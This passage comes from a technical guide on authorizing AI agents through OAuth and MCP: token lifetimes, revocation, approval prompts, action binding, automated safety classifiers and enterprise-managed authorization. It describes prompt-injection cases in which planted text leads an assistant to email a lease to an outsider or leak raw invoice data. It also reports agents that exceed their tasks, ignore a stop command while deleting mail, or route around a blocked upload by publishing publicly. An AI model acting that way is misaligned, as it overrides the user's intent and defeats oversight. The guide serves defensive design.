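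In these two incidents, however, the attackers were inside the environment where the client ran. They could have taken the keys along with the tokens if both were stored together. If the keys had been in hardware that signs requests but never releases a key, the attackers could have made requests only while they had access to that environment. Shutting down the environment would then also have ended the attacker's access to Vercel's Google accounts. MCP's core list of standards doesn't include DPoP, so an ordinary MCP token works for anyone who has a copy.

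Google Workspace has a setting that blocks every outside application an administrator hasn't reviewed. Averlon argues that this setting would have stopped the Vercel incident at the first step, which seems right if no administrator had already approved the application. The setting makes employees wait for a review of each new tool, and it depends on the reviewer to notice that a tool's maker might fail to protect its tokens.

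### Expiry and rotation

The access token, the refresh token and the grant itself can each expire. Lodderstedt and colleagues' sample access token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour. This limits a thief who gets only the access token, but one who also gets a usable refresh token can obtain a new access token every hour until the refresh token or the grant ends.

A client can request lasting access through a scope called `offline_access`, if the authorization server offers it. Under the Model Context Protocol, MCP servers should not list this scope among their requirements, because a client may want long-lived access but doesn't need it to reach any file. An assistant that only needs to produce one summary could leave out `offline_access`, and a careful storage company would then let its access end after an hour.

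Rotation, which replaces the refresh token at each use, can also reveal a theft. Suppose a thief copies the assistant's refresh token at 01:00 and redeems it at 01:10. He receives a new refresh token, and the old one stops working. At 02:00 the assistant presents the old token. This reuse shows that two parties have held the same token, but not which one is the thief, so the authorization server can cancel the whole grant. By then the thief has had access for 50 minutes, and he keeps it until his last access token expires if the resource server continues to accept that token.

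Rotation exposes a stolen token only if the assistant comes back and tries to use its own copy. If the user is on holiday for two weeks, the thief can keep rotating the token for two weeks. If the maker has shut the product down, as Context.ai did, the assistant never returns and the conflict between the two copies never appears. The authorization server can limit the thief's access by setting a fixed end date that rotation can't extend.

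Legitimate clients can also trigger reuse detection. If the assistant's connection drops just after the server has replaced the refresh token, the assistant never receives the new token and tries the old one again. The server treats this as a sign of theft, and the assistant loses access in the middle of a task. MCP requires rotation only for public clients, so the rule would not cover a hosted service that can keep a secret, even though both incidents involved hosted services.

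### What revocation can't undo

Revocation ends a grant early. The user can revoke a grant on the storage company's site, or a client that has finished its work can ask the authorization server to cancel the client's tokens. MCP's core list of standards doesn't include the OAuth standard for such requests, so an assistant can't assume that every authorization server will accept one.

Even a successful revocation may not take effect immediately. Some resource servers check a token with the authorization server before accepting it, so they reject a revoked token at once. Others only check the signature on a token that carries its own details, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires. This is another reason to keep access tokens short-lived.

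Revocation also applies only to future requests that use the token. It leaves the following in place:

- copies of the files that the client has already read;
- changes, deletions, sent messages and public links;
- passwords and keys that appeared in the files;
- any other account that the attacker has entered in the meantime.

Vercel warns its customers about the third item. Deleting a project or account is not enough, because a stolen database password still works, so customers have to replace their secrets first. Larsen and colleagues gave Drift's customers the same advice after the tokens had stopped working. Because of the fourth item, revoking Context.ai's token in April would not have removed the attacker from Vercel, since he was by then using the employee's own accounts.

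A broad grant is also harder to revoke. If the assistant uses one grant for six tasks, cancelling it because of a suspicious link also stops the other five, so the user may hesitate to cancel.

### A useful list of connected agents

Many services have a page that lists connected programs. A name and a "Remove" button don't give the user much to go on. For the assistant after its month of tasks, the storage company could show this:

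```
Assistant  (assistant.example)

May do:         read files            since 1 Sep    last used today
                change files          since 8 Sep    last used today
                read contacts         since 15 Sep   used once
                create public links   since 15 Sep   used once
                see file activity     since 17 Sep   used once
                delete files          since 29 Sep   used once
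Can reach:      all 1,240 files
Last activity:  opened 14 files at 02:10 today
Ends:           1 December 2026

[Remove a permission]   [Remove this program]
```

The dates show how the permissions accumulated, and she can probably remove those marked "used once". The company can enforce a removal by leaving the removed scope out of the assistant's next access token. "Last activity" could alert her to a theft if she knows her laptop was off at 02:10. The authorization server should build the list from its own records and those of the resource server, because a malicious client would misreport its own activity.

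After she clicks "Remove this program", the page should list what will remain, such as the link to the lease that the assistant created, and offer to delete it. If she connected the assistant through a proxy such as Bridge, the storage company's list can show only Bridge, so Bridge has to offer its own list. It can build this list from the register of approved clients that MCP requires it to keep for each user.

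### Renewal during long tasks

Short grants are a problem for an agent that works for hours. Suppose the assistant starts comparing all 38 contracts at ten in the evening and needs until eight the next morning. If access tokens last an hour, it has to replace them nine times, and a refresh token lets it do that without waking the user. If the company required the user's approval every hour, the assistant would stop at eleven with about four contracts done. If it was also correcting dates, some contracts would have new dates and others old ones.

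More frequent prompts would not necessarily make her safer during the day either. In Yan's experiment, people who had asked to decide each case themselves still approved most of the unneeded actions, and people are unlikely to think harder about a ninth identical request than about the first.

It is better to keep access tokens short-lived, let them renew silently, and end the grant when the task is finished or at a fixed time, whichever comes first. For the overnight comparison, the fixed time could be noon the next day. Jia and Peng similarly advise revoking the tokens when a task succeeds or finally fails. But a thief who has taken the tokens won't revoke them, so the authorization server has to enforce the fixed time itself. Before starting, the assistant should check that the grant lasts as long as the job is expected to take and includes every scope it expects to need. If not, it can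 ask the user at ten, while she is still at her desk.

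## Approving a connection and approving an action

Suppose the user wants the assistant to email her landlord a summary when the overnight comparison is done. At 10 p.m. she approves one more scope, `mail:send`. At 2 a.m., while she is asleep, the assistant reads a supplier's message containing hidden instructions to send the lease to `archive@leases.example`, and it does. The mail service delivers the message because the token is valid and has the right audience and scope.

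Even if her consent to the connection had been fully informed, it might not have prevented this. She agreed to let the assistant send mail, but nobody asked her about this email. *Action approval* is a person's decision on one operation, such as sending a specific file to a specific address. Consent to the connection comes earlier and covers every operation the scope allows.

An agent can also exceed its task even when no attacker is involved. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use.

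Sometimes even the operation looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a vendor's note causes the agent to fill `report.csv` with raw rows from the invoices. The agent then requests approval to send that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

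### What OAuth, the host and the service can enforce

| | What it can check | What it can't know |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Whether the token is valid, meant for this service and broad enough for the operation | Whether the user wants this operation |
| The agent's host | The tool, its arguments and what the user asked for | What the operation will really do at the service, unless the service reports it |
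| The service | The actual effect, such as who will gain access or how many files will disappear | What the user asked the assistant to do |

The host is the natural place for a prompt because it can stop a call before the call leaves the user's machine. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MCP specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The quality of the prompt therefore depends on whoever built the host. Li and colleagues found that some hosts offer fairly precise permissions for their built-in functions but only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" for MCP tools. A user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file search in her sales folder also lets the tool search her whole home directory.

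The host's code has to enforce the pause for approval. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A service can apply its own limits whichever host sends the request. It could keep deleted folders for a month or refuse to let agents share files outside an organization. Trojanowski, in *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents*, suggests letting the user type a transaction limit into the consent form. The authorization server puts the limit in the token, and the service can refuse any transaction above it. Trojanowski also recommends fresh consent before a high-privilege operation. Step-up authorization can obtain that consent, but it normally adds a scope that the agent can reuse, so the approval isn't limited to one operation.

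### Once, per session, per operation or by rule

A host can ask for approval once per tool, once per session, or before every operation, or it can apply rules that the user sets in advance. The four approaches would work as follows if the contracts were in an account that belongs to the user's employer.

| | Read `lease.pdf` | Share it outside the organization | Delete the folder `Drafts` |
|---|---|---|---|
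| Once | Covers every later read of any file | Any file can go to any outsider, months later | Any folder can disappear, months later |
| Per session | Covers reads until she closes the session | One approved share lets others through that day | One approved deletion lets others through that day |
| Per operation | 38 prompts for 38 contracts | One prompt with the file and the recipient | One prompt with the folder and its contents |
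| By rule | "Allow reads in `contracts`" | "Ask, and never share `payroll`" | "Never", or "Ask" |

A rule for reading saves the user 37 prompts and still keeps the assistant out of other folders. Sharing and deletion can do lasting damage, and they happen rarely enough that asking each time adds few prompts. Approving them once or per session is too loose, because the assistant may read a stranger's instructions between the first share and the second.

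A rule replaces later decisions only if the person writing it commits to an answer in advance. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, while those who wrote rules blocked 39.6%. Rules reduced prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision in advance, with 16 set to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "never" rules stopped all 31 unneeded actions that they covered, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other rules were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the groups were not fully randomized.

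Software also has to work out which rule applies to which tool. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions, on a set of tools chosen to include hard cases. Under a simulated "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should have left alone.

### Permissions that widen by degrees

Li and colleagues try to make rules easier to write by building them from the user's answers to prompts. Their program, ConLeash, checks each call between the host and its MCP servers and describes the call by four properties:

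- *l*ᵢ, where the data comes from
- *l*ₒ, where it goes
- *τ*, whether it is sensitive
- *E*, the effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

ConLeash orders permissions from narrow to broad. An exact file is narrower than its parent folder, which is narrower than the whole local file system. The internal network is narrower than the public internet, and the agent's own working context is a separate destination. For sensitivity and effects, a smaller set is narrower. A call with properties *φ* falls within an approved boundary *φ*′ only if it does so on every count:

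*φ* ⊑ *φ*′ if and only if *l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′, *τ* ⊆ *τ*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′.

Suppose the user keeps copies of the contracts in a folder on her laptop and has allowed the assistant to read non-sensitive files there. ConLeash would let the assistant read another contract in the folder without asking her. It would ask before letting the assistant email one, because the data would leave the assistant's context for the public internet. It would also ask before letting the assistant delete the folder, because her approval doesn't cover deletion.

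When ConLeash prompts the user, it offers choices of different breadth. For a file at `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user can allow access to that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. For an email, the options limit both which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls. If several rules apply to a call and the most specific ones conflict, ConLeash prompts the user again.

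The user can also state a prohibition in plain language, such as "never send files outside `/project/` to external recipients". A language model translates it into a formal rule that no later approval can override. ConLeash tracks sensitivity from step to step, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file, the archive counts as sensitive too.

The ordering ranks the internal network below the public internet, which is questionable because permission to contact any public address then also covers internal ones. The internal network is the more valuable target for server-side request forgery.

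To test ConLeash, Li and colleagues built ConsentBench, a set of 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 real MCP servers. A language model wrote the sequences from the servers' tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. In 203 sequences every call stayed within its permissions, in 640 a call crossed a boundary, and in 141 a call broke a stated prohibition. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls it should have stopped or asked about.

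These scores measure how well ConLeash follows its own definitions, not whether its boundaries match what users want, because the researchers produced the correct answers by simulating its authorization procedure. Prohibitions were harder to enforce than boundaries. ConLeash handled the whole sequence correctly in 86.4% of the prohibition cases with one server and 73.9% of those with several. For example, it could not express "never add external attendees to calendar events" because its rules can't distinguish internal email domains from external ones.

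The researchers then replayed 50 work sessions from six developers that contained 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 boundary crossings and compared how many each method caught.

| Method | Crossings caught |
|---|---|
| "Always Allow" for a tool or a server | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions | 6 (2.1%) |
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |

The comparison favors ConLeash, because Li and colleagues defined a crossing in ConLeash's terms. They acknowledge that auto mode has a different goal, which is to stop dangerous actions. Writing to a second project folder counts as a crossing even if the user wanted it. But one of the calls that auto mode let through deleted a folder in a project the agent wasn't working on, which a user would probably want to know about.

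Sixteen people also used ConLeash and an ordinary "Allow / Deny / Always Allow" prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but ConLeash's lasting permissions were limited in scope. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of calls without asking, and it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. It could not interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The results are encouraging for a small study, but they concern convenience and preference more than whether people refused harmful calls more often.

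The reported delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the rule check. The language model that classifies the call takes another 4.69 seconds unless the system has prepared the answer in advance. Li and colleagues exclude a compromised operating system, attacks on ConLeash itself, and malicious MCP servers from the threats they consider, so they do not claim that their design protects the user from the attacker's lease-comparison server.

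### How often people approve

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision covers a whole piece of work.

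The same post reports a more direct test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a result that supports replacing manual prompts. Still, such a low refusal rate makes it hard to treat manual approval as a reliable safeguard for long coding sessions.

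Many people turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. These include 80 reports in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31, some of them the same reports, in which the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

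More informative prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each use one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
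| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, because each interface had only 20 participants. The interface with the best result also took about twice as long to use as the one with the worst. At 33 seconds per prompt, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, and few people would keep that up.

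### The arithmetic of repeated prompts

If a person wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *p*, and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of at least one wrong approval in *n* harmful requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Here *n* counts only the harmful requests. If an assistant shows 100 prompts a week and one in 500 is harmful, the user will see about ten harmful requests a year.

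| *p* | 3 harmful requests | 10 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 24.2% | 56% | 94% |
| 40.3% | 79% | 99% |
| 86.4% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last three values of *p* come from Hossain and colleagues' best interface, Yan's participants who decided on every action, and Anthropic's testers. The actions and people differed, so the rows are not a ranking of the interfaces. Keeping the chance of any mistake below 5% over ten harmful requests would require a *p* of about 0.5%, far below anything these studies measured.

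The independence assumption fails when people get tired, because answering more prompts can make them less likely to catch a harmful request. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a more careful person approves 10% of harmful requests when fresh and 30% when tired. If five harmful requests come early and five late, the chance of approving at least one is 90%, compared with 65% if the rate stayed at 10%.

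Stable differences between people have the opposite effect. If 40% of people approved every harmful request and the other 60% refused every one, the average *p* would be 40%. The chance that a randomly chosen person makes at least one mistake in ten requests would also be 40%, not 99%. Real groups fall in between. Yan's participants who wrote rules approved 66.8% of the unneeded actions they saw, an average of 5.7 actions each. Under the formula, nearly all of them would approve at least one, and 33 of 35 did.

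### Approval on a separate device

The user was asleep when the supplier's message arrived, so an approval prompt on her laptop would have stopped the work until morning. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, sends the approval request to another device, usually a phone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends CIBA for agents that need approval long after the user gave them a task.

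1. The assistant asks the authorization server for approval. It identifies the user and can include a *binding message*, a short text about the request.
2. The authorization server sends the request to the user's phone.
3. She approves or refuses it there.
4. The assistant learns the outcome in one of three ways. In *poll* mode it keeps asking the server, in *ping*, mode the server tells it when a decision is ready, and in *push* mode the server sends the full result.

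The assistant can continue with other contracts while it waits. Because approval happens on a separate device, a malicious program on the laptop also can't click "Approve" itself. But CIBA doesn't reduce the number of decisions. Otsuka and colleagues object that human approval through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents, and South's own report warns that people facing thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. CIBA is therefore better suited to approving an occasional email to an outsider than to approving each contract the assistant reads.

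The request may also reach the user while she is doing something else, with less context than she would have at her desk. She couldn't evaluate a message such as "Assistant needs your approval to continue", because it doesn't name the action. Even a precise message is only text supplied by the client and doesn't restrict the token. If she approves "Email the summary to your landlord" and the server issues an ordinary `mail:send` token, the assistant can use it to email the lease to someone else.

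### Binding an approval to one operation

For the email at the start, a prompt could look like this:

```
Send this email?

To:          archive@leases.example (outside your organization)
Attachment:  lease.pdf, version 7
You asked:   "Compare the contracts and email my landlord a summary"
Undo:        not possible after sending

[Don't send]   [Send this email]
```

Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's instruction word for word and taking the tool, file and recipient from a record of the call, not from the agent's description of it. The "Undo" line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action.

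The approval then has to apply to that email and nothing else. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. One way to prevent this is to compute a fingerprint of everything she saw, together with an expiry time and a number that the system uses only once:

*h* = SHA-256(user, client, operation, arguments, file version, expiry, one-time number).

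Just before the operation runs, the system recomputes *h* from what it is about to do. It proceeds only if the two values match and the approval hasn't expired or already been used. If the assistant changes the recipient, the values differ and the assistant has to ask again. Zhu and Wang use a similar single-use permit for the resources that agents acquire, and check it again when it takes effect.

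Approval should apply to a specific version of a file, because an agent could otherwise get approval for a harmless `report.csv` and then replace its contents. Similarly, if the user approves deleting a folder of 14 drafts and a colleague then adds a signed contract, the approval should no longer be valid.

A host can check that the user approved an action only when the call passes through it. A thief who has copied the token can call the service directly. The service can stop the thief only if it requires proof of approval for each sensitive operation, such as a token whose `authorization_details` name the recipient and the file. An ordinary scope is too general to show that the user approved a specific operation.

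Binding ensures that only the approved operation runs, but the user may still approve the wrong one. In the invoice example, she could approve the exact version of `report.csv` without realizing that it contains raw rows. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested a monitor that records which data went into each file and blocks an action if it breaks the user's instruction or if the record is incomplete. In 120 harmful runs for each of two small language models, the monitor reduced the number in which the damage occurred from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also stopped four legitimate runs for each model. When the monitor received only part of the record, only 76.7% of legitimate runs finished.

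### Automatic approval and its errors

Software can also reduce fatigue by approving routine actions itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers. The first two need no approval: reading and searching files, and making edits inside the current project, which a programmer can review and reverse. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. This makes it less likely that the agent's arguments or a planted instruction will lead the classifier to approve something it should block.

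In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, which is about two wrong blocks a week for someone whose agent takes 100 actions a day. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

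In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Treating consent to a connection as approval of every action is a similar mistake.

The classifier still did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve each action would have raised the total to 943. This result supports automatic review over habitual clicking, but it is weak evidence about a careful person who makes three decisions a day. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

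Anthropic's other evidence is less clear. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside test, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its newest models with permission checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models.

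The software's response to a detected risk also matters. In one of Yan's groups, a model sent all seven unnecessary actions to participants to approve or reject, and they approved 46.1%. Claude Code instead blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids relying on a tired reviewer, but the agent's next attempt needs the same check. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it.

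Anthropic's tiers suit programming better than working with stored contracts. Reading a project's source code is usually harmless, but once the assistant has read `salaries.xlsx`, a later email can disclose its contents. A host could therefore approve reads automatically only inside the folder the user has chosen, and ask before anything leaves the organization. The storage company can reduce the damage from a wrongly approved deletion by moving the folder to a trash that the assistant has no permission to empty.

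## Authorization when no user is present

An approval prompt is useful only if someone is there to answer it. A personal assistant agent often works while its user is asleep, and some agents work for a whole company, with no particular person to ask. Someone still has to authorize the agent's access, and who that is depends on the arrangement.

| | Who decides | Whom the token can name | Who is accountable for the permission |
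|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's agent under company policy | An administrator, for everyone the policy covers | The employee and the client | The company, through the administrator who set the policy |
| An agent under its own authority | The person who registers the agent and its scopes | The agent alone | The agent's named owner |
| An agent that hands work to another agent | The first agent, within limits set by its user or company | The user and both agents | Whoever allowed the first agent to delegate, or its operator if nobody did |

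"Accountable" here means having to justify the permission and being able to withdraw it. Legal liability is a separate question. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They are promoting their own architecture to fill this gap, but their point holds for OAuth because a token normally identifies a user and a client but not the administrator who allowed the connection.

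### When the employer decides

Suppose the user's firm has 2,000 employees and keeps its contracts at the storage company. Under ordinary MCP authorization, each employee who connected the assistant would see the storage company's consent screen. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, moves the decision to grant access to the firm's *identity provider*, the service employees use to sign in to work applications. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable.

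In this example, the firm uses a version of the assistant hosted on its maker's servers. The steps follow the Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*.

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the firm's identity provider, `id.firm.example`. The assistant receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who she is.
2. She asks about the contracts. The assistant contacts the MCP server, gets a 401 response and finds the storage company's authorization server.
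3. The assistant sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests a grant for `login.storage.example`, with the scope `files:read`.
4. The identity provider checks that it issued the ID token to this client. It then applies the administrator's policy, which can depend on the employee's role and groups. It can refuse, or allow fewer scopes than the assistant requested.
5. If the policy allows the request, the identity provider signs an *identity assertion grant* and returns it.
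6. The assistant presents the grant to the storage company's authorization server and authenticates with the credential it registered there.
7. The authorization server checks the grant, finds the employee's account and issues an access token. It doesn't show a consent screen.

Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the contents of the grant. For this request, it could look like this:

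```
{
  "iss":       "https://id.firm.example",
  "sub":       "U1042",
  "aud":       "https://login.storage.example",
  "client_id": "assistant-hosted",
  "resource":  "https://mcp.storage.example",
  "scope":     "files:read",
  "jti":       "7f31c9",
  "iat":       1788253200,
  "exp":       1788253500
}
```

The first four fields give the identity provider, the employee, the only authorization server that may accept the grant, and the client that may use it. `jti` is a unique number for this grant. The last two fields give the grant's start and end times in seconds, which are five minutes apart.

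Even if the identity provider approves access, the storage company's authorization server can refuse the grant or narrow the scopes under its own policy. It also issues the access token itself. Atlassian, which has offered the flow in a private beta, describes the same division of work.

The administrator's decision in step 4 is an example of *administrator consent*, in which one person approves a client for many people's accounts. We earlier defined *A* as the set of (user, client) pairs with a recorded approval. When an administrator approves client *k* for a group *G*, the effect is

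*A* → *A* ∪ (*G* × {*k*}),

so one decision can add 2,000 pairs. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, a connection in Claude previously required action from both an administrator and each user. With the extension, only the administrator has to act.

### What the service has to verify

Since the service no longer asks the employee, its security depends on the checks in step 7. Parecki and colleagues require the service to reject a grant if `aud` names another server or `client_id` doesn't match the client presenting the grant. The `client_id` check prevents a program from using a copied grant under its own identity.

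The storage company has many corporate customers, each with its own identity provider, and it also has to trust each provider only for that customer's staff. An attacker could open a business account there, register an identity provider that he controls, and sign a grant containing the employee's email address. The signature would be valid, and if the company looked up accounts by email address alone, it would give him a token for her files.

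Anthropic's guide for service developers calls for a separate list of trusted issuers for each customer. The Model Context Protocol advises services to identify people by `sub` and to use email addresses only to match accounts that existed before the company adopted this flow.

The client also has to be known in advance. Anthropic rules out dynamic client registration because the identity provider puts a fixed client ID in every grant, and a new ID would never match it. A client ID metadata document could work, since both servers would identify the client by the same URL.

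Parecki and colleagues recommend the method only for clients that can keep a secret. Public clients should send the user to the ordinary consent screen. The example uses a hosted assistant because the one on the user's laptop is a public client. Model Context Protocol nevertheless lists Visual Studio Code, a desktop program, among the early adopters, and the announcement doesn't explain how the program authenticates.

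### Refusing and revoking access in one place

An ordinary MCP client uses whichever authorization server the MCP server specifies. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* contrasts this with the extension, under which the company's identity provider controls which services the client may reach. If the attacker's lease-comparison server requires a sign-in, the assistant must request a grant addressed to `login.leases.example` from `id.firm.example`. The identity provider refuses because no administrator has approved that service, so the employee doesn't have to judge an unfamiliar hostname.

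Employees also see fewer prompts. The Agentic AI Foundation calls asking each user to consent "the wrong model" for companies. The studies of approval prompts partly support this, because people approved many requests they should have refused, even when the descriptions were clear. A new employee who has to connect a dozen services on her first morning is unlikely to examine each prompt.

There are two ways around central policy. The first is to connect to a server that requires no sign-in. Anthropic notes that such a server never returns a 401, so the client never reaches a point where it can present a grant. The lease-comparison server in the original example worked this way, and the identity provider would have had no record of it. The firm would also need a list of allowed servers in the host.

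The second is the ordinary OAuth flow. Parecki and colleagues allow an agent to fall back to an interactive flow when a service doesn't support identity assertion grants. If the storage company still lets the firm's employees approve clients themselves, an attacker can send them to a genuine consent screen. Administrators have to turn off employee approval at each service, or at least restrict it to clients they have reviewed.

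Revocation is also less immediate than it may sound. Model Context Protocol describes revocation at the identity provider as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients." Suppose the employee leaves at noon and an administrator disables her account. The identity provider stops issuing grants at once, but the assistant may have received one just before noon. It can exchange that grant until it expires, and the new access token then lasts for its own full term. If *g* is the time left on the grant and *a* is the lifetime of an access token, her assistant could keep its access for up to

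*g* + *a*.

The sample responses in the draft by Parecki and colleagues use lifetimes of 300 seconds for the grant and 86,400 seconds for the access token, so access can continue for just over 24 hours after the last grant is issued. With one-hour access tokens, the maximum is 65 minutes. Checking each token for revocation helps only once the service knows that the employee has left.

Short-lived access tokens cause the employee little inconvenience. According to Anthropic, Claude can use a refresh token from the identity provider to get a new grant, and then a new access token, without asking her to sign in again.

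### What central approval costs

One mistake in the policy can expose everyone it covers. If an administrator approves a malicious client for all 2,000 employees, the assertion flow gives none of them a chance to refuse. Under individual consent, the attacker would have to persuade them one at a time, and some would refuse. On the other hand, the firm can also undo the mistake in one place, and an administrator has more time and information than an employee in the middle of a task. A cautious firm can approve a new client for twenty people first and check the logs before approving it for everyone. The storage company can also limit scopes, but it can't tell that the administrator chose the wrong group.

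The employee also loses the chance to refuse the connection. This is reasonable for the firm's contracts, because they belong to the firm and she never had the sole right to decide who reads them. It is harder to justify for her work mailbox, which may hold messages about her health or a complaint about her manager. The firm may be technically able to connect an assistant to that mailbox, but this doesn't mean she has agreed to it. The host can at least show her which services the firm has connected and let her switch each one off. It can also still ask her before it sends a message or deletes a file.

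The arrangement doesn't cover personal accounts. The storage company won't accept a grant from the firm's identity provider for the employee's personal account, and it shouldn't, because the firm has no authority over her family photos. To connect that account to the same assistant, she has to use the ordinary consent screen. Model Context Protocol presents this separation as an advantage, since an employee who never has to choose an account can't pick the wrong one. The separation prevents that mistake, but if the assistant has both work and personal connections open, the model can still copy text from one to the other.

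Central approval also makes the employee's identity-provider refresh token more valuable to a thief, who could try to use it to obtain grants for every service the policy allows the employee. Parecki and colleagues require the identity provider to check that a refresh token belongs to the client presenting it, so the thief would need the client's credential too. An intruder already inside the assistant maker's servers, as in the Drift theft, might find both. The firm could cut off all the connections from one console, but only after it learned of the theft.

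For company data, these drawbacks seem worth accepting if the firm also controls which servers the assistant can contact. A firm can rely on the extension only once its suppliers support it. The Model Context Protocol project named Okta as the first identity provider and listed seven services, including Asana, Figma and Linear. WorkOS reports that the general release for Claude added Datadog, Notion and Slack. The extension is never active by default, so a firm has to check each client and service it uses.

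### An agent under its own authority

Some work doesn't belong to any one employee. Suppose the firm runs an agent that checks every night which leases end within 90 days and writes a list to a shared folder. The agent needs access no matter who is on holiday, and it should keep working if the person who set it up leaves.

OAuth's *client credentials flow* is designed for such programs. It has no browser step, authorization code or consent screen.

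1. Someone at the firm registers the agent with the storage company, selects its scopes and gives it a credential, such as a private key.
2. Each night, the agent authenticates to the authorization server and requests a token.
3. The authorization server checks the credential and the registration, then issues an access token.
4. The agent presents the token to the MCP server and reads the leases.

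The main parts of the request in step 2 are:

```
POST /token
Host: login.storage.example

grant_type=client_credentials
&client_id=renewals-agent
&scope=files:read
&resource=https://mcp.storage.example
&client_assertion=(a statement signed with the agent's private key)
```

The Model Context Protocol offers this flow as another optional extension. Hardt's OAuth standard restricts it to clients that can keep a secret. Under the standard, authorization servers should not issue refresh tokens for this flow, because the agent can authenticate again. Anyone who steals the agent's credential can also authenticate as the agent.

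A user's absence doesn't by itself justify giving an agent its own authority. If an employee asks an assistant to compare contracts overnight, the task is still hers, so the assistant should use the access it holds on her behalf. If it served the whole firm under its own authority, it would need permission to read everyone's files and could become a confused deputy, giving employees files they aren't allowed to read.

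### A register entry in place of consent

When a user approves a connection, she knows why she wants it and may notice if something goes wrong. For the renewals agent, the firm has to put these things in writing. A register entry could look like this:

```
Agent:      renewals-agent
Purpose:    list leases that end within 90 days
Owner:      R. Okafor, property records
Services:   mcp.storage.example, using login.storage.example
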